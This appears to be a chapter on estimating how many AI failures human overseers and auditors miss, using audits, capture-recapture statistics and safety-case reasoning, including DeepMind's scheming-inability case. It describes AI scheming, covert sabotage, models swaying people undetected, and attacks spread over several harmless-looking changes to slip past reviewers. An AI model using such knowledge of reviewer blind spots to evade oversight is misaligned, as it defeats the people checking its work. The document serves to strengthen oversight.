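Tests with planted failures take a lot of preparation, but most organisations already have some evidence from ordinary work. A review team's log shows which outputs it flagged, and customer complaints show some of what it missed. These records cover real failures in real conditions, but only the ones somebody noticed. Suppose a team stops 120 failures in a month and customters later report five more. The team appears to have caught 120 of 125 failures, or 96%. But the 125 excludes any failures that nobody noticed, which are also misses, so the team's true catch rate is at most 96% and could be half that.

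### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure how well a test detects a disease. Confirming whether a patient is ill requires a further examination, which may be expensive or unpleasant, so doctors mostly give it to people who tested positive. Sick people whom the test missed therefore tend to go uncounted. The resulting error is called *verification bias*.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an invented example of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. A test identifies 80 of the 100. If doctors examine everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, they will confirm those 80 cases and find only 2 of the 20 that the test missed. The test then seems to detect 80 of 82 cases, or 98%.

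Begg and Greenes (1983) worked out the standard correction. In terms of oversight, it is

catch rate = a × flagged outputs / (a × flagged outputs + b × approved outputs),

where a is the share of failures among the flagged outputs that someone examined afterwards, and b is the share among the approved outputs that someone examined. The second term in the denominator estimates the misses by assuming that the unexamined approved outputs fail as often as the examined ones.

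The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 people who came to a hospital with chest pain and had an ultrasound test for heart disease. Doctors gave the further examination to 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the examined patients, the test had detected 74% of the cases of disease. After the correction, the figure was 24%.

That 24% is reliable only if the 28 examined patients with negative tests were typical of all 407. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the method assumes doctors decide whom to examine from the test result alone. If doctors picked those 28 because they looked ill for other reasons, the correction counts too many misses. Alonzo also describes a method that assumes nothing about the unexamined patients and gives the full range of values the data allow. For this study, the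 share of disease detected could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

### A random audit of approved outputs

An organisation can avoid that assumption by examining a random sample of approved outputs. Suppose an AI system produced 10,000 outputs in a month. Before release, reviewers flagged 300, of which 120 contained a failure, and approved the other 9,700. An auditor then examined a random sample of 1,000 approved outputs and found eight failures.

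| | Flagged | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 300 | 9,700 |
| Outputs examined afterwards | 300 | 1,000 |
| Failures found | 120 | 8 |
| Estimated failures in total | 120 | 78 |

Eight in 1,000 is 0.8%, and 0.8% of 9,700 is about 78 misses. The reviewers' catch rate is therefore 120/(120 + 78), or about 61%. Pooling the examined outputs without scaling up the misses would give 120 catches among 128 failures, or 94%. Reviewers also flagged 180 of about 9,800 sound outputs, a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. Together, the catch rate and false-alarm rate give a d′ of about 2.4.

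The estimate is imprecise because the audit of 1,000 outputs found only eight failures. The 95% interval for the failure rate among approved outputs is 0.35% to 1.57%, which implies between 34 and 152 missed failures and a catch rate between 44% and 78%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows how unstable the correction becomes when an audit finds very few misses. In its example, a clinic scans 500 people for cancer, and 40 of the 400 with normal scans have a biopsy anyway. The scan's corrected detection rate is 57% if five of those biopsies find cancer, 77% if two do, and 100% if none do. Cronin and Vickers also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100%. The study had found no missed cases among the women it examined, and one missed case would have lowered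 the rate to 70%.

An audit that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If the auditor had found none in her 1,000 outputs, the formula would give a catch rate of 100%, but the data would show only that the rate is at least about 80%, at 95% confidence.

After four months with the same failure rates, the auditor would have examined 4,000 outputs and found 32 failures, and the interval would narrow to about 52% to 69%. She could also narrow it by examining a larger share of the outputs likely to contain failures, as long as she chooses at random within each group and knows each output's chance of selection. Suppose 1,700 of the approved outputs are long and unusual and contain 68 of the misses, while the 8,000 routine ones contain 10. If she examines 500 from each group, each failure she finds in the first group counts as 3.4 and each in the second as 16. This would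 reduce the error in the estimated number of misses by about a third, roughly as much as doubling the size of a purely random audit.

### When the auditor misses failures too

These figures all assume that the auditor finds every failure in the outputs she examines. If she finds only half, the eight failures she found imply 16 in the sample and about 155 among all the approved outputs. The reviewers' estimated catch rate then falls from 61% to about 44%, with an interval of 28% to 64%.

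The auditor may well do worse in the audit than on ordinary failures, because the audit contains only failures that a reviewer has already missed. It helps to give her more time and better evidence, such as the original documents or news of how a case turned out.

Her false alarms have the opposite effect, and they matter more because failures are so rare. If she wrongly marks one sound output in 250 as a failure, about four of the eight failures she reports are really sound outputs. The reviewers would then have missed about 39 failures and caught 76%. A second expert should check every failure the auditor reports, which takes little time when there are only eight.

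To estimate how much the auditor misses, the organisation could include in her review outputs that customers have since shown to be wrong, and count how many she finds. But these errors, like other past incidents, are probably easier to catch than the rest. The organisation could also hire a second auditor and compare what the two find.

### Two auditors and the failures they share

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of the population. Software engineers have used this method, called *capture–recapture*, since the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain in a program.

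Suppose two auditors separately examine the same large set of approved outputs. The first finds 60 failures and the second finds 50, of which 30 are the same. The second auditor found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests that she finds half of all failures. If her 50 are half, there are 100 in total. In general,

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

The two auditors found 80 different failures between them, so about 20 remain unseen. The overlap also gives a catch rate of 60% for the first auditor and 50% for the second. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out, the calculation needs only the number of failures that each inspector found alone and the number that both found.

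An organisation can also use the method on overseers directly. A second reviewer examines everything the overseer sees, without knowing the overseer's verdicts. The overseer's estimated catch rate is the share of the failures the second reviewer found that the overseer also caught.

Planted failures can take the place of the first auditor, an idea that Harlan Mills proposed for software in 1972. If testers catch 40 of 80 planted defects and also find 60 natural ones, the program originally contained about 120 natural defects. This estimate is too low if planted defects are easier to find than natural ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites an objection that they are much easier to find.

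### Failures that neither auditor can see

Suppose the outputs contain 150 failures, of which 80 are findable and 70 leave no sign that either auditor could recognise. The first auditor finds 60 of the 80 and the second finds 40, with 30 in common. The formula estimates the total number of failures as 60 × 40/30, or 80. Since the auditors found 70 distinct failures together, this estimate implies that only 10 remain unseen, when 80 do. It also implies that the first auditor caught 75% of the failures, when she caught 40%.

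The estimate is wrong even though the auditors made no mistakes. The 70 invisible failures can't affect it because they appear in none of the three numbers used to calculate it. A larger number of findable failures would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

A milder version of this happens whenever some failures are harder than others for both auditors. Suppose each auditor finds 90% of 50 easy failures and 20% of 50 hard ones. On average, each finds 55, and they have 42.5 in common, most of them easy. The estimated total is then about 71, although there are 100 failures and each auditor has at least a 20% chance of finding any one of them.

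The covariance from the discussion of earlier checks explains the error. If p and q are the two auditors' chances of finding a failure, then in a large set of failures

estimated total ≈ true total × E[p]E[q] / (E[p]E[q] + Cov(p, q)).

The estimate is right when the covariance is zero and too low when the covariance is positive. In the example with easy and hard failures, each auditor has an average chance of 0.55 of catching a failure and the covariance is 0.1225, so the estimate is 71% of the true total.

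Sharing information, like sharing blind spots, makes the estimated total too low. *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg* reports simulations of two sources that each record half of 1,000 cases. When the sources are independent, they share about 250 cases and the formula gives a total of about 1,000. When they share about 400, it gives about 625. Two auditors who discuss their findings, or who both read an AI tool's comments first, are likely to overlap too much in the same way. If they instead divide the work, so that one checks the arithmetic and the other the legal reasoning, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

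Two sets of findings aren't enough to tell which of these has happened. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because testing whether two are independent requires a third. But a third auditor wouldn't help with the 70 failures if she couldn't see them either.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to use the overlap without assuming that all failures are equally hard. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, explain that her formula, published in 1987, gives a lower bound on the total. With T auditors, it is

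total ≥ failures found + ((T − 1)/T) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₁ is the number of failures that exactly one auditor found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found.

Suppose two auditors have the same chance p of finding a particular failure, though p varies from failure to failure. The expected number of failures that both find, f₂, is the sum of p² over all failures. The expected number that only one finds, f₁, is the sum of 2p(1 − p), and the expected number that neither finds is the sum of (1 − p)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of p(1 − p) can't exceed the sum of p² times the sum of (1 − p)². The expected number that neither finds is therefore at least f₁²/(4f₂), and equals it only if every failure is equally hard to find.

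In the example with 60, 50 and 30, 50 failures were found by only one auditor and 30 by both, so the bound is 80 + 2,500/120, or about 101. This is slightly more than the earlier estimate of 100 because the derivation assumes equally skilled auditors, and these two weren't. In the example with 70 invisible failures, the bound is about 83, which is valid but far below the true total of 150.

Because the formula gives a minimum number of failures, it gives a maximum catch rate. This maximum can show that an overseer is worse than claimed, but not that she is good enough. The maximum is also subject to chance, particularly when f₂ is small, because the formula divides by f₂.

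### How well it worked on software

Briand and colleagues checked the estimates of several capture–recapture methods against known defect counts. They used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals looked for defects in requirements documents. One document, for a cash machine, contained 29 known defects, and another, for a parking garage, contained 27. Briand and colleagues calculated what each method would have estimated from the findings of every possible group of two or more inspectors.

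The typical estimate was too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to rely on, and the best one for groups of three was typically more than 27% off. With four or more, methods that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Chao's formulas came closest on average but occasionally gave extreme overestimates. Briand and colleagues preferred the *jackknife*, which extrapolates from how many defects a smaller group would have missed.

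The "true" totals counted only defects that somebody had found. If the documents also contained defects that nobody noticed, all the estimates were even further below the real totals.

Other researchers have tried to correct the underestimate. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* adjusted the results with a factor based on experience and reported an improvement, though according to Briand and colleagues, the inspectors in that study were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried correcting each estimate by the error in earlier inspections, and found theoretical and empirical limits to this approach. A fixed correction is risky because the share of hard defects can change from one document to the next. *Capture-recapture in software inspections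 after 10 years research*, a review, found that most studies recommended the jackknife estimator but that the field still needed experience from practice.

So in AI oversight, two auditors are enough to show that failures remain, but too few to estimate how many. Four or five would give a better estimate of the number of findable failures. Few organisations will pay for that many on every output, so it makes sense to use several auditors on a small random sample and one on the rest.

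### 152 undetected failures in 695 incidents

Public databases of AI incidents are another possible source. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two of them, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and sorted them into 12 types of failure between people and AI agents. They define "agent" broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants. One type, "failure goes undetected", covers 152 incidents (22%) in which nobody noticed an error before it affected people or later actions.

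In one of the 152 cases, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government with invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge. An academic outside the firm noticed the errors after publication. In another, an AI tool for building websites wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the fault.

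The 22% is not a miss rate, because Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. If an overseer stopped a failure in time and nothing came of it, the dataset leaves the case out. Most of the other 543 incidents (78%) are not catches. In 60, for example, someone could see the problem but had no chance to stop it before it took effect, and in 42 an attempt to regain control failed. (An incident can belong to more than one type.) If a catch has to prevent the harm, the catch rate in a collection of harmful incidents will be near zero however good the overseers are.

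The collection also leaves out failures that nobody has ever noticed, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody eventually detected even the 152 "undetected" failures. A company's own log usually leaves out misses, whereas this collection leaves out both the catches and the best-hidden misses, so it has no simple correction.

Comparisons within the collection are also unreliable. Undetected failures make up 25% of incidents in which a person took part in each step (114 of 453), but 16% of those in which the agent worked more independently (38 of 242). Journalists may report different kinds of failure for different kinds of system, so this difference doesn't show that people are better at noticing failures when agents work more independently. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of their counts.

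The methods in this section do work for the narrower task of estimating what share of the relevant database entries the researchers found. They checked a random 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had passed over, and 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 228 relevant entries and found roughly 75% of the total, with an interval of about 67% to 83%.

The overlap between the two databases also allows a capture–recapture estimate. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 and the other had 16, with six in common. The formula gives a total of 53, compared with the 30 that the databases list between them. Both rely on press reports, so they probably overlap more than independent sources would, which makes 53 too low. But some incidents may be in both databases with "agent" in only one of their titles, which would make the estimate too high.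 The estimate covers only incidents that could have reached the press, so it excludes failures that nobody noticed.

### Harm in real coding sessions

The Anthropic post that reports the controlled test of permission prompts also compares human and automated oversight in real use. The company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe any harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live business database.

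Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks each action, the figure was 2.4%. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

We can't calculate a miss rate from either percentage without also knowing how many harmful actions the users and the classifier stopped, which the post doesn't report. It also doesn't give the number of sessions. Chance could plausibly explain the gap if each group had 100 sessions, but would be unlikely to if each had 1,000.

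The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions in total, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe. Flagging many harmless manual sessions could instead make auto mode look worse than it is. We can't tell whether either happened without knowing what share of all sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

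The comparison leaves out harm that the safety systems didn't flag. If those systems share blind spots with auto mode's classifier, they will tend to miss the harmful actions that the classifier let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The grading could add to this bias. The classifier checks whether an action fits what the user wanted, and the grading model judged something similar, so both may wrongly treat the same action as requested.

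Users' choice of mode is probably the most serious problem. Auto mode did not become the default until August, so those who used it in May and June had generally chosen it. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users were already doing that, manual sessions offered more opportunities for severe harm. Suppose that in either mode, 10% of flagged sessions involving live systems contain serious harm, compared with 1% of other flagged sessions. The published gap would then appear if 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions involved live systems. A difference that large in the kind of work is not implausible.

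The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches. A longer session contains more actions that could go wrong, so the gap might have been wider if the company had counted harm per action.

Restricting the comparison to accounts that agreed to share data matters less for the gap between the two modes, unless the people who agreed differ between modes. But it limits how far the result applies. For instance, companies with confidential code may be less likely to agree and may also review commands more carefully.

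Finally, a harmful action in a manual session may have run without anyone being asked to approve it. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users have a rule that allows every command, and that another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. Auto mode does not apply such rules. Part of the gap may therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed, which reflects how people configure the tool rather than what they notice.

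The same mode looked safer in the comparison and the controlled test, and the comparison is some evidence that the amount of serious harm that got through was lower in auto mode. It can't show how much lower, or how often people catch harmful actions. A better study would randomly assign users to a mode, randomly sample sessions whether or not they were flagged, and have people who don't know the mode check the grades.

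### What to record

An organisation can't recover most of the necessary information later, so it has to start keeping it before it needs an estimate.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every output or action the overseer saw, including those she approved | A random audit of approved work |
| The time and reason for each flag, what was actually wrong, and whether the flag prevented harm | Separating catches from false alarms and late discoveries |
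| How the auditor chose each item, and its chance of selection | Scaling up from the sample to all approved work |
| Each auditor's findings before any discussion, in enough detail to match them | Capture–recapture |
| When each later failure began, who noticed it and when | Measuring detection delay and checking what the audit missed |
| The system's version, the checks already applied, and whether a person or a standing rule approved the action | Separate catch rates for different conditions |

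Wang and colleagues list several details missing from both public databases, including how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether it had to ask for approval at any point, and whether anyone could undo the result. An organisation can usually get these details from its own logs. These details help show whether an overseer overlooked a failure or never had a chance to stop it.

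Keeping every approved output may be impractical or illegal, for example if the outputs contain medical details. The organisation can instead pick the audit sample at random as reviewers approve outputs, without telling them which ones it picked, and delete the rest on the normal schedule. It still has to count the outputs it deletes, because the auditor could not have scaled eight failures up to an estimate of 78 without the figure of 9,700.

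## Using the catch rate in a safety case

Carmakers, chemical companies and nuclear operators have long had their own rules for setting the *credit* for human action, meaning the reduction in risk that a safety case may attribute to someone stepping in. Their methods are useful for AI systems too, but their numbers mostly describe people who faced an obvious problem and knew what to do about it.

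### Credits for drivers and plant operators

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics, rates each fault by how badly it could injure someone, how often cars are in situations where it would matter, and how well people could control it. These ratings determine how rigorously the carmaker has to develop the part. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, which describes the 2011 edition, a fault is in controllability class C2 if at least 90% of drivers or other road users are "usually" able to avoid harm. Neighbouring classes differ by a factor of ten, so the threshold for C1, the next more controllable class, is about 99%.

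These thresholds are not catch rates. Electronic Design points out that the standard doesn't specify which drivers make up the 90% or define "usually". If "usually" means more than half the time, a fault could qualify for C2 even though drivers avoid harm only about 45% of the time (90% × 50%). If it means nine times out of ten, drivers avoid harm at least 81% of the time.

The credit also depends on someone being present to react. The standard defines controllability in terms of people's "timely reactions", and EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* notes that without a human driver the class is always C3, "uncontrollable". Any harm that an AI agent can complete overnight while its user sleeps should also be classed as uncontrollable.

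In *layer-of-protection analysis*, chemical companies multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical failure probabilities of 10% for an operator's response to an alarm and 1% for a trained person under no stress. If the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year, the operator fails to deal with one alarm in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years.

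The chemical industry's 10% failure probability means a catch rate of 90%. The closest published figure for AI oversight comes from the browser game, where players stopped 88% of obviously destructive commands. Overall miss rates in the studies ranged from about a third to 94%, or three to nine times the chemical industry's 10%.

The gap is less surprising because the 10% applies to an operator who is responding to an alarm and doesn't have to notice the problem herself. Engineers normally claim this credit only if the alarm is clear, the operator has practised the response, she has enough time, and neither she nor the alarm depends on the equipment that failed. A defect that passes every automated check sets off no alarm, so the credit doesn't apply to it. Even when there is an alarm, people may not act on it. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 56% of developers accepted malicious code after a monitor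 had warned them about it.

Nuclear operators use *human reliability analysis*, which estimates the chance of error for a specific task. Two well-known methods from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission are THERP (1983) and SPAR-H (2005). SPAR-H starts with a 1% chance that someone misdiagnoses a problem, then adjusts it for the conditions. Barely adequate time multiplies the chance by 10 and high stress multiplies it by 2, so an operator facing both has a 20% chance of misdiagnosing the problem. If she has too little time to act, SPAR-H sets the chance of failure at 100%.

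THERP also adjusts for dependence between people. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of failures. If they worked independently, 16% of failures would get past both. Under THERP's "high dependence", once one person has erred, the other's chance of error rises from P to (1 + P)/2, which is 70% here, so 28% get past both. This rule of thumb for the overlap that the covariance measures is a reasonable stopgap when nobody has data on the overlap.

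The adjustments apply to AI oversight better than the starting values do. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed 61% of silent defects, about 60 times SPAR-H's base error rate for diagnosis. IDHEAS, a newer method that Wen describes, covers 20 influences on performance, including unreliable information, unfamiliar situations, distraction and mental fatigue. These influences make a good checklist for designing a test of overseers. But the method's error probabilities come from nuclear plant simulators, and there is no reason to expect them to fit someone reviewing an AI agent's code.

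### DeepMind's reliance on ordinary oversight

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers don't share. DeepMind reasoned that to do this inside the company, a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. Gemini did poorly on tests of both.

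The argument about stealth depends on human oversight. DeepMind observed that supervision of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. A model under comparable supervision would therefore have to be as stealthy as those few people. DeepMind noted that the comparison might fail if an AI system acts faster than people can respond, has more opportunities to do harm, or writes code that reviewers can't follow. Companies may also supervise it less closely than they supervise employees, especially if it produces a lot of code. DeepMind considered these doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future.

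*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read it separately to avoid influencing each other. They then checked the logic of every step, modelled the system and its surroundings, worked out ways the system could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote counter-arguments to the parts that mattered most.

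The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had asserted, but not shown, that ordinary oversight is effective. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under such oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper and called the claim an intuitive analogy. DeepMind also didn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can block it, or how quickly they can act. The reviewers also pointed to DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

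They gave two main counterexamples. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases, a single bad change got through ordinary controls without needing stealth.

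These examples refute the claim as DeepMind worded it in the diagram, but they are weaker evidence against its underlying argument. Both were accidents, while DeepMind was reasoning about deliberate sabotage. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, or more than 100 deaths, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. We also can't tell from two disasters how many bad changes the same controls had stopped. They do show that even a high catch rate can be inadequate when one missed failure can do this much damage.

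The main criticism would stand without the examples, because a safety case has to provide evidence for what it relies on. DeepMind could fairly reply that the reviewers judged a research paper by the standards of a deployment decision. The reviewers acknowledge that they couldn't tell which it was. DeepMind had an opportunity to comment on a draft of the review but doesn't appear to have published a response.

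### Replacing the assumption with a measurement

Several months later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagine a company called RobotCorp that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They argue that DeepMind's case was partly about control, because it relied on DeepMind's own oversight. RobotCorp would buy the model without that oversight.

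They replaced the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on humans with a quantity that RobotCorp could measure. This is the share of planted harmful changes that its checks and reviewers stop before the code enters the product, at a false-alarm rate the company can sustain. The opponent they describe writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes, but it can't alter the tools that check its work. The claim applies to one version of the model, its supporting software and its permissions. After any update, the agent may only propose changes until it has passed the tests again.

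Barrett and colleagues show what a testable claim looks like, but they haven't set the detection rate RobotCorp would need, and RobotCorp has no results yet.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and challenging safety cases. A case consists of claims, the arguments that connect them, and the evidence that supports them. Each step in the argument needs a *side-claim* that explains why the step is justified. The case's writers then search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and either answer each one or have somebody assess and explicitly accept the remaining risk.

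Here is how a company might write the claim for engineers who review an AI agent's code after automated tests:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next three months, reviewers will catch at least 70% of the failures that pass the automated tests, before release, while flagging no more than 5% of sound changes |
| Scope | The current agent and tests; experienced engineers; 20 minutes per change; at most 400 changes a week |
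| Argument | Reviewers caught at least this share in a test, so they will catch at least this share at work |
| Side-claim | The test's failures were as hard to notice as those at work, and reviewers worked under the same conditions |
| Evidence | A test with planted failures, a random audit of approved changes, and records of what happened after each warning |

Most of the doubts concern the side-claim:

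| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| *Selection:* the failures that pass the automated tests are harder to notice than those in the reviewers' test | A catch rate on natural failures that passed the real automated tests |
| *Unlike conditions:* reviewers saw more failures than usual, or had fewer distractions | A test during ordinary work with rarer failures, and a random audit of approved changes |
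| *Slow onset:* a failure builds up over several changes or weeks | Planted failures spread over time, with the detection delay compared with the time available |
| *Shared blind spots:* reviewers miss the same things as the automated tests, or as each other | Results for each check and reviewer on the same failures |
| *Ignored warnings:* reviewers notice a problem or receive a warning, but the change goes ahead | Records that follow each correct warning until someone has stopped the harm |
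| *Growing volume:* the agent produces more changes than reviewers can examine | A catch rate measured at the highest permitted volume, and a mechanism that blocks releases above it |

A signed review doesn't resolve any of these doubts. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but can't in practice judge independently. The company's evidence should therefore show what reviewers caught and whether they had the time, expertise and authority to act on it.

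RobotCorp would have two people review every safety-relevant change and hide the agent's explanation from them at first. Barrett and colleagues note that this protects reviewers from being influenced, but not from missing a well-hidden fault. They propose a trial in which only one group of reviewers sees the explanation, to measure how many faults each group catches and whether reviewers catch fewer as they work through more changes. To test whether reviewers catch slow-developing failures, they propose planting attacks, each spread over two to five changes that look harmless individually.

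The share of failures caught can drop quickly if the agent's output outgrows what reviewers can examine. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the failures in the changes they examine, and they can examine 400 changes a week. If the agent produces 400 changes a week, and 100 failures over three months, 20 get through. If its output grows to 1,000 changes a week with the same error rate, it produces 250 failures over the same period. Reviewers can examine only 40% of the changes, so they catch 32% of the failures and 170 get through. They could examine every change by spending eight minutes on each instead of 20, but the original test didn't measure their catch rate at eight minutes.

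*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for tracking such doubts, or defeaters. Each card records the claim or evidence affected, why the doubt matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how the company is dealing with it, and what risk remains. If an unanswered defeater could mean that the catch rate is below the level the safety case needs, the company has no basis for using the higher figure until it is answered, even though the defeater doesn't prove the claim false.

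### The lowest catch rate that would do

Suppose 100 failures pass the automated tests over three months. At the 80% catch rate the company claims, human overseers would miss 20 of them. At a rate corrected to 40% to account for strong blind spots, they would miss 60.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm the safety case allows. If N failures reach the reviewers and the case holds with at most L uncaught, the lowest acceptable catch rate is

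C* = 1 − L/N.

With 100 failures and a limit of 30, C* is 70%. A rate of 80% leaves some room, and a rate of 40% is far too low. (If L is at least as large as N, the case doesn't need the reviewers at all.)

The company should compare C* with the lower confidence bound on the catch rate, not the best estimate. For example, suppose C* is 70%. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 independent planted failures, the best estimate is 80%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 68%, so the claim fails. If they catch 80 of 100, the lower bound is about 72% and the claim passes, provided that the planted failures represent the real ones.

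N is also an estimate. If an audit suggests that between 80 and 120 failures pass the tests, the company should calculate with 120, which raises C* to 75%. Even the larger test would then be inadequate. With the limit fixed at 30 uncaught failures, the required catch rate rises quickly:

| Failures that reach reviewers | Lowest acceptable catch rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 200 | 85% |
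| 300 | 90% |

When an agent produces more work at the same error rate, its reviewers therefore have to catch a larger share of the failures with less time for each change. The company can also use the table to decide where to put its effort. Reviewers who catch 40% of failures would be good enough if better automated tests cut the number reaching them from 100 to 50, as long as the remaining 50 weren't the harder ones to catch.

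A safety case about rare disasters requires a far higher catch rate. RobotCorp's case allows a probability of 1 in 40,000, over three months, that scheming by the agent causes unacceptable harm, such as a death or a loss of more than $10 million. Suppose the probability without safeguards were 1 in 1,000. If reviewers were the only safeguard, they would have to stop 97.5% of the attempts that would otherwise cause such harm. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to catch all of 119 planted attacks, and those attacks would have to be of the kind reviewers are worst at spotting rather than an average mix.

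### When intervening does harm

The calculations so far count only what overseers fail to stop, but an overseer can also spoil work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when the losses outweigh the gains. Suppose an AI agent fails at a share p of its tasks when left alone. Intervention rescues a share r of those failures and ruins a share d of the tasks that would have succeeded. The success rate changes by

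p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if

p > d/(r + d).

In one test, a small AI model, the critic, predicted whether an agent was about to fail. When it expected failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of questions that required several steps of research, the interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. With the same critic, another agent's success rate fell by at most about four percentage points.

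The critic helped when failure was already very likely. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes, so it should help only when the failure rate is above 82%. The agent was above that threshold, and in the full test its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the better type of warning. Only about one pilot task in ten succeeded without help, so the 56% comes from very few cases and the threshold is rough.

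In these cases the interruptions came from machines, and people may interrupt more sensibly. The formula still applies to human overseers if r is the catch rate and d is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the chance that a false alarm causes a new failure. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of failures and flags 5% of sound changes, and half of her false alarms lead someone to break working code. Then d is 2.5% and the threshold is 4%. If only 1% of 10,000 changes contain a failure, her reviews fix 60 failures and cause about 248 new ones.

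She may still be worth having, because the formula treats every failure as equally bad. If an uncaught failure does ten times as much harm as a broken change, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, and her reviews prevent more harm than they cause. Most false alarms also only waste time. They are more dangerous when stopping is itself risky, as when someone shuts down a hospital system during an operation.

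A safety case that counts the benefits of intervention should therefore subtract the harm that interventions cause. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small pilot to estimate p, r and d before deployment. They also found that when interruptions ruin more attempts than they rescue, letting the agent finish several attempts and then choosing the best works better. An overseer can do the same only if the attempts have no lasting effects before she chooses.

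### If nobody can establish the catch rate

Sometimes a company can't collect enough realistic failures, or its lower bound falls short of C*. It then has to change the system or the claim, and it has four main options:

| Option | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim less credit | Lowers the catch rate to what the evidence supports, possibly zero | Other safeguards have to make up the difference |
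| Limit the harm possible | Reduces the harm each failure can do | The limits need their own evidence, and the AI system must not be able to change them |
| Make actions reversible | Gives people more time to catch a failure | Someone still has to notice it, and undoing it has to repair all the damage |
| Narrow the use | Reduces the number of failures, and may leave those that are easier to catch | People may use the system outside the permitted area |

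The company can always claim less credit for its reviewers, which takes no work by itself but often shows that the case doesn't hold. With 100 failures, a limit of 30 and no credit for reviewers, the company is over the limit by 70. It could get under the limit without relying on reviewers to notice anything. One way is to cap what the agent can spend or delete, if that cut the average harm to a quarter. Another is to keep the agent away from the payments system, if 75 of the 100 failures would occur there.

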